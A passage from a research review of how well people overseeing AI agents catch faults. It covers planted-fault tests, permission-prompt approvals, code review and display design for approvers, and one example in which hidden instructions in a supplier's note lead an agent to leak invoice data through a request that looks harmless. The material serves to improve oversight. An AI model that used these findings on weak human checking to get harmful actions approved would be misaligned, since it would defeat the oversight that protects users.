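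An approver's result will likewise depend on which faults the tester chooses. Many managers would stop a plan to "delete all patient records", but that would not show whether they understood the consequences of replacing last month's copy. An organisation should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of fault as well as the average.

The participants who looked again had both a warning and more time, so either could have helped. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by giving each group different instructions before a single review. The code under review had two flaws. It could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

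| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to focus on security made a large difference, and giving them checklists as well added no significant improvement. The share who found the weak protection roughly tripled. Braz and colleagues describe the improvement as eightfold because they compare odds, which are the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who did not.

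Many reviewers who were given no security instructions could presumably have found the flaws if they had looked for them. Some said afterwards that they had concentrated on the code's structure or readability. The wording of a planted-fault test therefore affects its result. A manager told to "check this plan for anything that could harm patients" will probably catch more faults than a manager who sees the usual "Approve?" button, so a test of everyday performance should use the usual button.

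These experiments do not give a d′, because each participant reviewed one flawed piece of code and no sound code. The participants were also people willing to finish an unpaid online study, and 357 of the 522 who opened the 2022 experiment dropped out.

The position of a fault may also matter. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which reviewers commented less on files that appeared later in a review. If the tester always puts the fault in the last step of a plan, a low catch rate may only mean that people stopped reading before reaching it.

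### What reviewers ask of AI-written code

Reviewers increasingly have to judge code that an AI agent wrote. Two 2026 papers report on the same survey of 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Many wanted a person to be accountable for the code.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked respondents what they had started or stopped doing since code changes written with AI became common. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 59.5% described asking for information such as the reasons for a change, which parts AI had written, or who would be responsible for it. One respondent would not treat a mostly AI-generated change as ready for review if "no human can explain or maintain it." Another said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output." These reviewers want someone who can explain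 the code, as a teach-back test would require.

Reviewers also said they set themselves a higher standard for AI-written code. In Rahman, Alam and colleagues' *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 55.2% said they were most often satisfied with AI-written code when they could reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Fewer relied mainly on tests for AI-written code (23.8%) than for human-written code (41.0%). If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to check it, 43.9% would block the change if AI wrote it, compared with 19.4% if a human did.

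These are reports of what people believe they do, and the paper describes an experiment that gives reason to doubt them. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

Records of actual reviews also conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' accepted changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers' scrutiny declined, but both could be true if more changes were reviewed, each less thoroughly. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code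 was the developer who had run the agent. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison with human-written code can reverse depending on whether this developer is counted as an independent reviewer.

In Lyu, Williams and colleagues' *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), builders of coding agents use the term "comprehension debt" for what happens when people approve code faster than they can understand it. Planted faults could show how large this debt is in a particular team, which neither opinions nor review counts can do.

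### Interpreting catches and misses

An approver can reject a faulty plan without understanding the fault. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, the code contained both a vulnerability, which was an unchecked number, and an ordinary programming error. Eight participants who missed the vulnerability said they had mistaken the other error for it. A test that recorded only "approve" or "reject" could have counted them as having found the vulnerability.

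The tester should therefore ask for a reason after each decision, and then ask a direct question about the fact that the fault contradicts.

| Decision on the faulty plan | Approver can explain the fault | Approver cannot explain the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Probably understood it | Had another objection, noticed a surface cue or was lucky |
| Approves | Overlooked it at the time, or saw it and accepted the risk | Did not understand it, or lacks the knowledge to recognise it |

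If approver A correctly explained only 22 of the 30 faults, the organisation should report that A rejected 75% of the faulty plans and explained the fault in 55%.

Surface cues are features that let someone spot a planted item without understanding it. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that flaws in the combined image sometimes make fake threats in baggage look unrealistic, so a screener could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. In written plans, the cue might be a clumsy sentence or a word such as "replacing" that appears only in the faulty versions. As with quiz questions, the tester can check for cues by seeing whether people who know nothing about the practice or its rules can pick out the faulty plans.

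Reviewers may miss a fault because they aren't paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds drift more often when there is rarely anything to find. Braz and colleagues asked participants why they had missed the flaws. For the unchecked number, ten blamed a lack of attention, nine had focused on other aspects of the code, and six lacked knowledge or experience. For the SQL injection, those who missed it even after the warning most often cited a lack of knowledge.

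Their warning can help separate these causes. After a manager approves a faulty plan, the tester says that it contains a serious problem and lets them read it again. A manager who then finds the fault had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it the first time. One who still can't find it may need training or a colleague who knows the database. Some managers will find the fault only because they had more time, so the tester should also let a few managers reread the plan without the warning.

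### Testing staff without notice

A planted-fault test works best if approvers do not know which plans are fake, which requires some deception. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from all 14 radiologists and approval from the hospital's ethics board before they began. They gave the planted cases invented names and kept them out of the official records. The radiologists knew they were in a study but not which cases belonged to it, and none reported recognising a planted case.

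An organisation can follow the same principle by telling staff that planted plans will appear at unannounced times over the next six months, why they are being used, and who will see the results. This notice may make people more alert than usual, which would make the test less realistic. The effect is probably small if planted plans are rare, and secret testing could do the organisation more harm if staff found out. Employees are also less free to refuse than volunteers, because they may worry about how a refusal will look. Staff should have a say in the rules and a way to opt out without their manager knowing.

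Debriefing should include the people who missed the fault. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the system revealed that a case was planted only when a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal, so radiologists who missed a cancer were not told at the time. Braz and colleagues showed every participant where the flaws were and explained the danger. For the dental plan, the debriefing would show the manager the altered step and explain why it made the deletions permanent. The tester can delay debriefing until everyone has taken the test if word might spread, but should correct a dangerous misunderstanding immediately if the manager is also approving real plans.

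One person's test results are rarely reliable enough to justify a penalty. If a manager catches two of four planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 7% to 93%. Team results are more reliable and less threatening. If the organisation plans to use individual results, as airports do when they send screeners for more training, it should tell staff before the test starts.

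If tests are frequent, a manager who sees an alarming plan may assume that it is another test and approve it, expecting the software to block it. The practice should tell managers to treat every plan as real, and should keep planted plans rare enough for that to be believable. It also needs to label planted plans in the approval log once the test is over. Otherwise an auditor could find an entry showing that the manager had authorised the permanent deletion of patients' records, and not know that the plan was a test.

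## How often people catch faults in agents' plans and actions

In three recent studies, people supervising AI agents missed most of the faults. Paid testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code, and people reading plans for everyday tasks distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones. The studies differ in what people judged, how common the faults were and what counted as catching one, so these figures are not estimates of a single rate. None of the studies tested whether people understood what they were accepting.

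### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of the three is the August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it could do no harm.

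Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check that it was about to turn on by default, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports the number of commands that only the tester or only the check blocked, and the rest of the comparison can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
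|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers stopped six of them. If these testers had reviewed the commands the check allowed, they would have caught about 5% of the dangerous ones.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop looks like habituation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command.

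Anthropic published no false alarm rate for either the check or the testers in the experiment, but the check was probably better than the testers at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, which is close to the share of all prompts that users reject in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8. The check would have to block two-thirds of safe commands for its d′ to be that low. That is very unlikely, since only about 10% of sessions included any denial at Gusto, a company that uses the check. The missing rates matter more for judging how much useful work the check interrupts.

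The 13.6% may be lower than the same people would achieve on their own projects. The testers had little reason to worry about code that was not theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues likewise pay less attention to prompts when the agent runs in a sandbox, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

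Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. Its article does not show any of the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands were of a kind the check handles well.

### Hidden defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do before they accept an agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", meaning that it broke one of the requirements but still passed the tests.

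Participants had to pass the tests before handing over their work, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

| Kind | Meaning | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work | Ratings from 1 to 5 for confidence and thoroughness |
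| Behavioural oversight | What people visibly do to check the work | Reading the code, rereading the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective oversight | Whether the checking works | Whether they found and fixed the defect |

A practice manager could show a lot of behavioural oversight by scrolling to the end of the dental plan, opening every panel and asking the agent whether the plan is safe. The manager might feel thorough and still approve the deletions.

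Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. Programming skill also seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups are very small. People with more experience of using agents did no better than the rest.

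### Where the checking broke down

Most participants tried to check the code, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the supplied tests. Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed the recordings and messages to see how far each person got. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
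| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

To catch the fault in the billing task, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and know that the balance should come to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed it, even though cancellations were part of the task. In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tried anything aimed at the task's particular requirements.

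An approver only has to reject a faulty plan, not repair it, so the four people who recognised the defect but failed to fix it would count as having caught it. Including them raises the catch rate from 39% to 45%. The five who misread the evidence on their screens would still have approved the plan.

Participants got better at checking in the second half of the session. They saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before (92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second), but they were better at choosing what to check and interpreting what they found. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

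### Confidence and other signs of a miss

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people fixed the defect than when they missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Learning their first-round results barely affected their confidence. An organisation that rechecked only the cases where approvers reported low confidence would have overlooked most of these failures.

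Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

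Time on the task differed most clearly, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent reviewing it. Participants typed nothing for 62% of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they didn't, so pauses in typing are not a sign of inattention.

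The study also tested whether sensors in smart glasses and a smartwatch could detect a lapse. Across all silent-defect tasks, the glasses recorded fewer eye fixations a minute for people who fixed the defect (147) than for people who missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements from the watch did not reliably distinguish success from failure, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. On this evidence, making approvers wear sensors would achieve little.

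An approver who has just seen an agent make an obvious mistake may check more carefully, but relax again after a single good result. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether or not they had already met an obvious fault in that round. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the obvious fault, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is based on just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

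Two features of the study probably raised these catch rates relative to everyday oversight. The agent's first attempt was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, and participants rated their own thoroughness after each task, which would remind most people to be thorough. However, the rates may have been lowered by the fact that nobody was going to use the code. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth more effort.

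### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

The study closest to plan approval is an older one, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The researchers recruited 248 people online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out one step at a time. One group of participants could edit the plans, another could correct the agent's actions as it worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could only watch.

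Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers separately rated every plan from 1 to 5. Participants got a "calibrated trust" score of 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The average score measures how often people's trust matched the quality of the plan.

| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Calibrated trust across the four groups | Correct results with no human involvement |
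|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | One step contains two transactions, but the agent performs only one action per step | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a television repair | The last step matches nothing the agent can do | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
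| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

People's trust matched the quality of the good plans because they trusted nearly every plan. The average score for matching trust to quality across all six tasks was about 0.50 in every group. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would also score 0.50, since three were good and three were flawed.

The scores can be converted into the catch rate and false alarm rate from the previous section. The score for flawed plans is the share of people who distrusted them, which is the catch rate. Subtracting the score for good plans from 1 gives the false alarm rate. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, both rates were about 13%. Their d′ was close to zero because they were no more likely to distrust a flawed plan than a good one.

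The score is a harsh measure of these participants because a flawed plan did not always fail. The researchers marked people down for trusting the credit card plan, yet the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time. People scored well for trusting the trip plan, which the researchers considered perfect, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. The currency plan is the fairest test because it never worked unless someone changed it. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, about 16% distrusted it.

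Being able to edit the plans did not improve calibrated trust on any task, and it reduced calibrated trust on the alarm task. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the currency plan's rating slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3, but lowered the average rating of all three good plans. The alarm plan's rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the agent then set the alarms correctly less often. Editing also made people less confident in the plans but no better at judging which ones to doubt.

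Correcting the agent during the work was more useful, at least for the trip. About 23% of people who could intervene ended up with a suitable itinerary, compared with about 5% of those who could not. Intervening did not make people better at judging whether the final result was right.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared, and today's agents would be unlikely to make these particular mistakes. The success rates in the table are therefore more outdated than the findings about people, since a stronger agent's mistakes may be just as hard to see in a tidy plan. The choice of tasks is a more lasting problem, because the three flawed plans were for the tasks that people considered riskier and the three good ones were for the safer tasks. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a plan's quality from that of risk. Participants also had little at stake,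 since they earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result.

### Higher catch rates in newer studies

Two studies from the second half of 2026 report both error rates, and people did considerably better in them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

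Their decisions varied widely by action. Only seven of the 34 allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 allowed it to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Other participants used different permission systems, one of which blocked fewer of the unnecessary actions. People reported feeling in control whichever system they used, so here too their sense of control was a poor guide to how effective their oversight was.

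In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler kind of fault. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

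Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Those who saw a short description of the action caught 45% of the harmful requests and rejected 8% of the safe ones. Those who saw the most informative prompt, which also gave the user's original instruction and the history of the file, caught 76% and rejected 14%. Some of the gain came from greater caution, but this group was also better at telling harmful requests from safe ones (d′ was about 1.8, compared with 1.3).

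| Study | What people judged | How common the faults were | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts during coding work | One per session | 14% | Not published |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code the agent had finished | Silent defects in one task in three | 39% fixed, 45% recognised | Not reported |
| He and colleagues | Plans they could not edit | Three in six | 13% | 13% |
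| Yan | Every action in a simulated day | Seven in 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Single actions | Six in 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | Single actions | Six in 12 | 76% | 14% |

The gap between Anthropic's testers and the people in the two newer studies may have several causes. Yan's participants and Hossain's volunteers only had to judge requests, and they judged at most 18. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish and might see dozens of safe prompts before the dangerous one. This is closer to ordinary use of an agent, where faults are rare and approval interrupts other work. But rarity cannot explain the results of He and colleagues, because half the plans in that study were flawed.

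In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate ways an agent can fail the person who delegated a task to it. The failures users considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. These are opinions, not catch rates, but they suggest that the worst faults may be the hardest to catch, which is another reason to report results for each kind of fault instead of relying on the average.

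### Why people missed the faults

A person may approve a faulty plan or action because they did not read it, did not understand it, did not care, trusted the setting to keep them safe, or saw the problem and accepted it. The organisation needs to know which reason applies, since training won't help someone who never reads the prompt.

Testers probably missed many of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment because they didn't read them. Professional testers should recognise a clearly dangerous command if they look at it, and the catch rate was lowest after many prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of practitioners said they approve requests by default. But the catch rate would also be low if testers didn't care about someone else's code or trusted the test environment. Anthropic could have learned more by asking each tester, right after the decision, what the command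 would have done.

The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues mostly did look at the work, so something else must explain the defects they missed. Beginners probably lacked some of the necessary knowledge. But the same group fixed nearly twice the share of defects after seeing that some of their earlier solutions were wrong, which suggests that many had the ability and hadn't used it.

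In the study by He and colleagues, reading a plan closely was not enough to catch its fault. A participant could understand every word of the currency plan and still miss the fault by forgetting how the agent turns a step into an action. The tutorial had explained this, but the plan didn't repeat it. Similarly, the original dental plan doesn't mention the overwriting.

Some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may have been deliberate. A person who lets the assistant add $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance. But that cannot account for all of them, because participants who had set standing rules for the assistant approved 24 of its 56 requests to do something unnecessary that they had earlier said it should never do.

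These causes can also affect one another. Balepur and colleagues found that students who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood their code less well than those who reviewed each file. Skipping the review may have limited their understanding, or students who understood less may have seen no point in reviewing.

Hossain and colleagues came closest to separating the causes of missed faults, because they tested comprehension as well as recording decisions. People answered 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly with the short prompt and 81.7% with the fullest one, so comprehension and catch rates rose together. People missed some faults with the short prompt because it left out the facts they needed.

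The published results give averages for each prompt and do not show whether the people who misunderstood a request were the ones who approved it. The percentages fit one comprehension question per decision, or 240 for each prompt. On that assumption, people who saw the short prompt made 164 correct decisions but gave only 137 correct answers, so at least 27 correct decisions came from people who had misunderstood something about the request. With the fullest prompt, people made 46 wrong decisions and gave 44 wrong answers. Misunderstanding could explain almost every mistake if these were nearly all the same cases, but none if they were different cases. The researchers could find out by matching each decision to the same person's answer, using data they already have.

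## Changing what the approver sees

In Hossain and colleagues' study, people understood more and caught more harmful requests when the prompt included the user's instruction and the history of the file. Builders who want the same improvement have to decide how much detail to show, which facts to put first and how often to ask for approval. A good display should help approvers notice faults without making them reject more sound plans. Several redesigns have made people faster or more confident without achieving this.

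### How much detail to show

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent's standard display shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

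In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants found the display wordy and repetitive. The list of actions could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

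The second study tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and could still open the full list of actions.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers misjudged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written account with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
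| Specification | The requirements the answer must meet and the assumptions the agent made | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart of the dental plan would encourage the same mistake. It would show merging, emailing, deleting and copying, which is a sensible order, but leave out the dangerous part, which is what the deletion does to particular records.

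The ranking is tentative because each summary had its own tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Some participants also felt lost when the specification separated the result from the steps that led to it, and they went back to the full list more often.

For the third study, the researchers therefore linked the requirements and assumptions to the full list of actions and the screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the standard display. Half the answers were wrong.

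| Measure | Standard display | New design | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

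Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and then corrected for small samples. When people missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new design. The standard deviation was about 1.35 points, so the difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value for time means people were faster.

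These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The interval for the time people took to catch an error runs from a large improvement to a slight slowdown, and the time saved across all judgements was only 12 seconds. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. Both intervals are also calculated as if each judgement came from a different person, although each participant made several.

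The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one. A study would need about 1,700 independent judgements of each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 73% and 77% accuracy. The new display may help a little, but this study provides no evidence that it helps people catch errors.

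Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks beside the requirements may have caused the false confidence. They prepared the new display by hand and ticked every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if it wasn't. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

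### Explanations and sources

Builders often add an explanation, hoping people will spot bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three sets of decisions with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Later work with language models found much the same. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them an answer from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Counting a participant who gave a different answer as having rejected the system's, the results were:

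| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the answer rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Explanations made participants less likely to reject either kind. Sources made them more likely to reject wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers.

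Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the system was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. This difference may partly reflect more careful people being more likely to click. The researchers had also found the sources generally accurate. Some participants said that just having links made an answer more credible, so links can reassure people who never open them.

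Explanations did help when they exposed a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the system answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

For the dental plan, the sentence "Removing inactive patients will make billing more accurate" would make the case for the deletion more persuasive but give the manager nothing to check. A link to the affected records would let them look for patients they know.

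### How often to ask

Approvers have limited time, so they can give each request more attention when there are fewer of them. The benefit depends on how the builder reduces the number of requests. Suppose a manager has ten minutes a day for 40 requests, each covering one action. That leaves 15 seconds per request. Combining them into five requests of eight actions gives the manager two minutes per request, but still only 15 seconds per action. If 30 of the actions are safe enough to need no approval, the manager can spend a minute on each of the other ten.

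Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a mathematical model for scheduling checks during a long task. Eight people who tried existing agents mostly disliked checking only at the end. When something was wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model estimates how long this takes for each possible time of the next check:

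expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time for the rest of the task) + (chance of an error × time to find it, fix it, redo the affected steps and finish the task)

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps contain no error is *pⁿ*. With steps that succeed 90% of the time, this is 59% after five steps and 35% after ten. Checking often wastes time when the agent is reliable, but checking rarely leaves more work to search and redo after a mistake. The model finds the fastest schedule by working backwards from the end of the task. Steps can differ in reliability and in how long they take. In one five-step example, once the person has verified step 1, the fastest schedule is to check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

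Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's schedule, they finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the extra checks. Each check took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the latest steps. The schedule cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early but by only 2% when it came in the middle, and it added 4.5% when the error came late.

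The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether people caught more errors, although 81% believed the checks reduced errors. The model also assumes that anyone who checks will notice an error, which is hard to accept given the catch rates in earlier studies.

A more serious limitation for approvals is that the model counts only lost time. In the model, the agent can redo any step it gets wrong, and the only compulsory check comes after the last step. At the dental practice, the agent would already have overwritten the billing company's copy by then. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting other losses too and requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The dental agent should therefore always stop for a check before the last step.

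In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built a spreadsheet agent that pauses depending on what each action changes. People who tried an early version found many tiny steps tiresome, but had trouble checking steps that combined too much. The finished agent pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and combines the small operations in between. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people caught errors that the researchers believe a review at the end would have missed. Under this rule, the dental agent would stop for the merging, the deletions and the copying. It might not stop for the emails, because they change no records. Emails can't be recalled, though, so approvals also need a rule for irreversible actions.

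### Shorter and simpler text

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand more when they have less to read. Each of 334 American adults received one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial, then had to answer 14 questions from memory.

| Form | Words | Correct answers | Could name the most common risk | Felt well informed |
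|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| Plain language, 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| Plain language, 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

The 14-page form worked best. The three-page form was just as easy to read, but its overall score was not significantly better than the original's. Nearly everyone felt well informed whichever form they read, so asking people how informed they felt would not have revealed the difference. The 14-page form used simpler words, removed repetition, put risks in tables and added timelines. Because these changes were made together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. In a survey of 192 adults, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues also found better test scores with a simplified form (*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*).

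Adding another medium may not help if people already understand the text. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, between 84% and 87% of people got at least five of seven questions right, whether they read the text alone or also had one of three videos.

Language models can now do the rewriting cheaply. In the largest test, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini simplified 31 short texts, and 4,563 people answered questions about either the originals or the simplified versions. They answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions. Each question had five options, so after correcting for guessing, the share who knew the answer rose from about 30% to 35%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points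 for biomedical articles but only 3.5 for legal texts, which are probably closer to consent forms. Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers.

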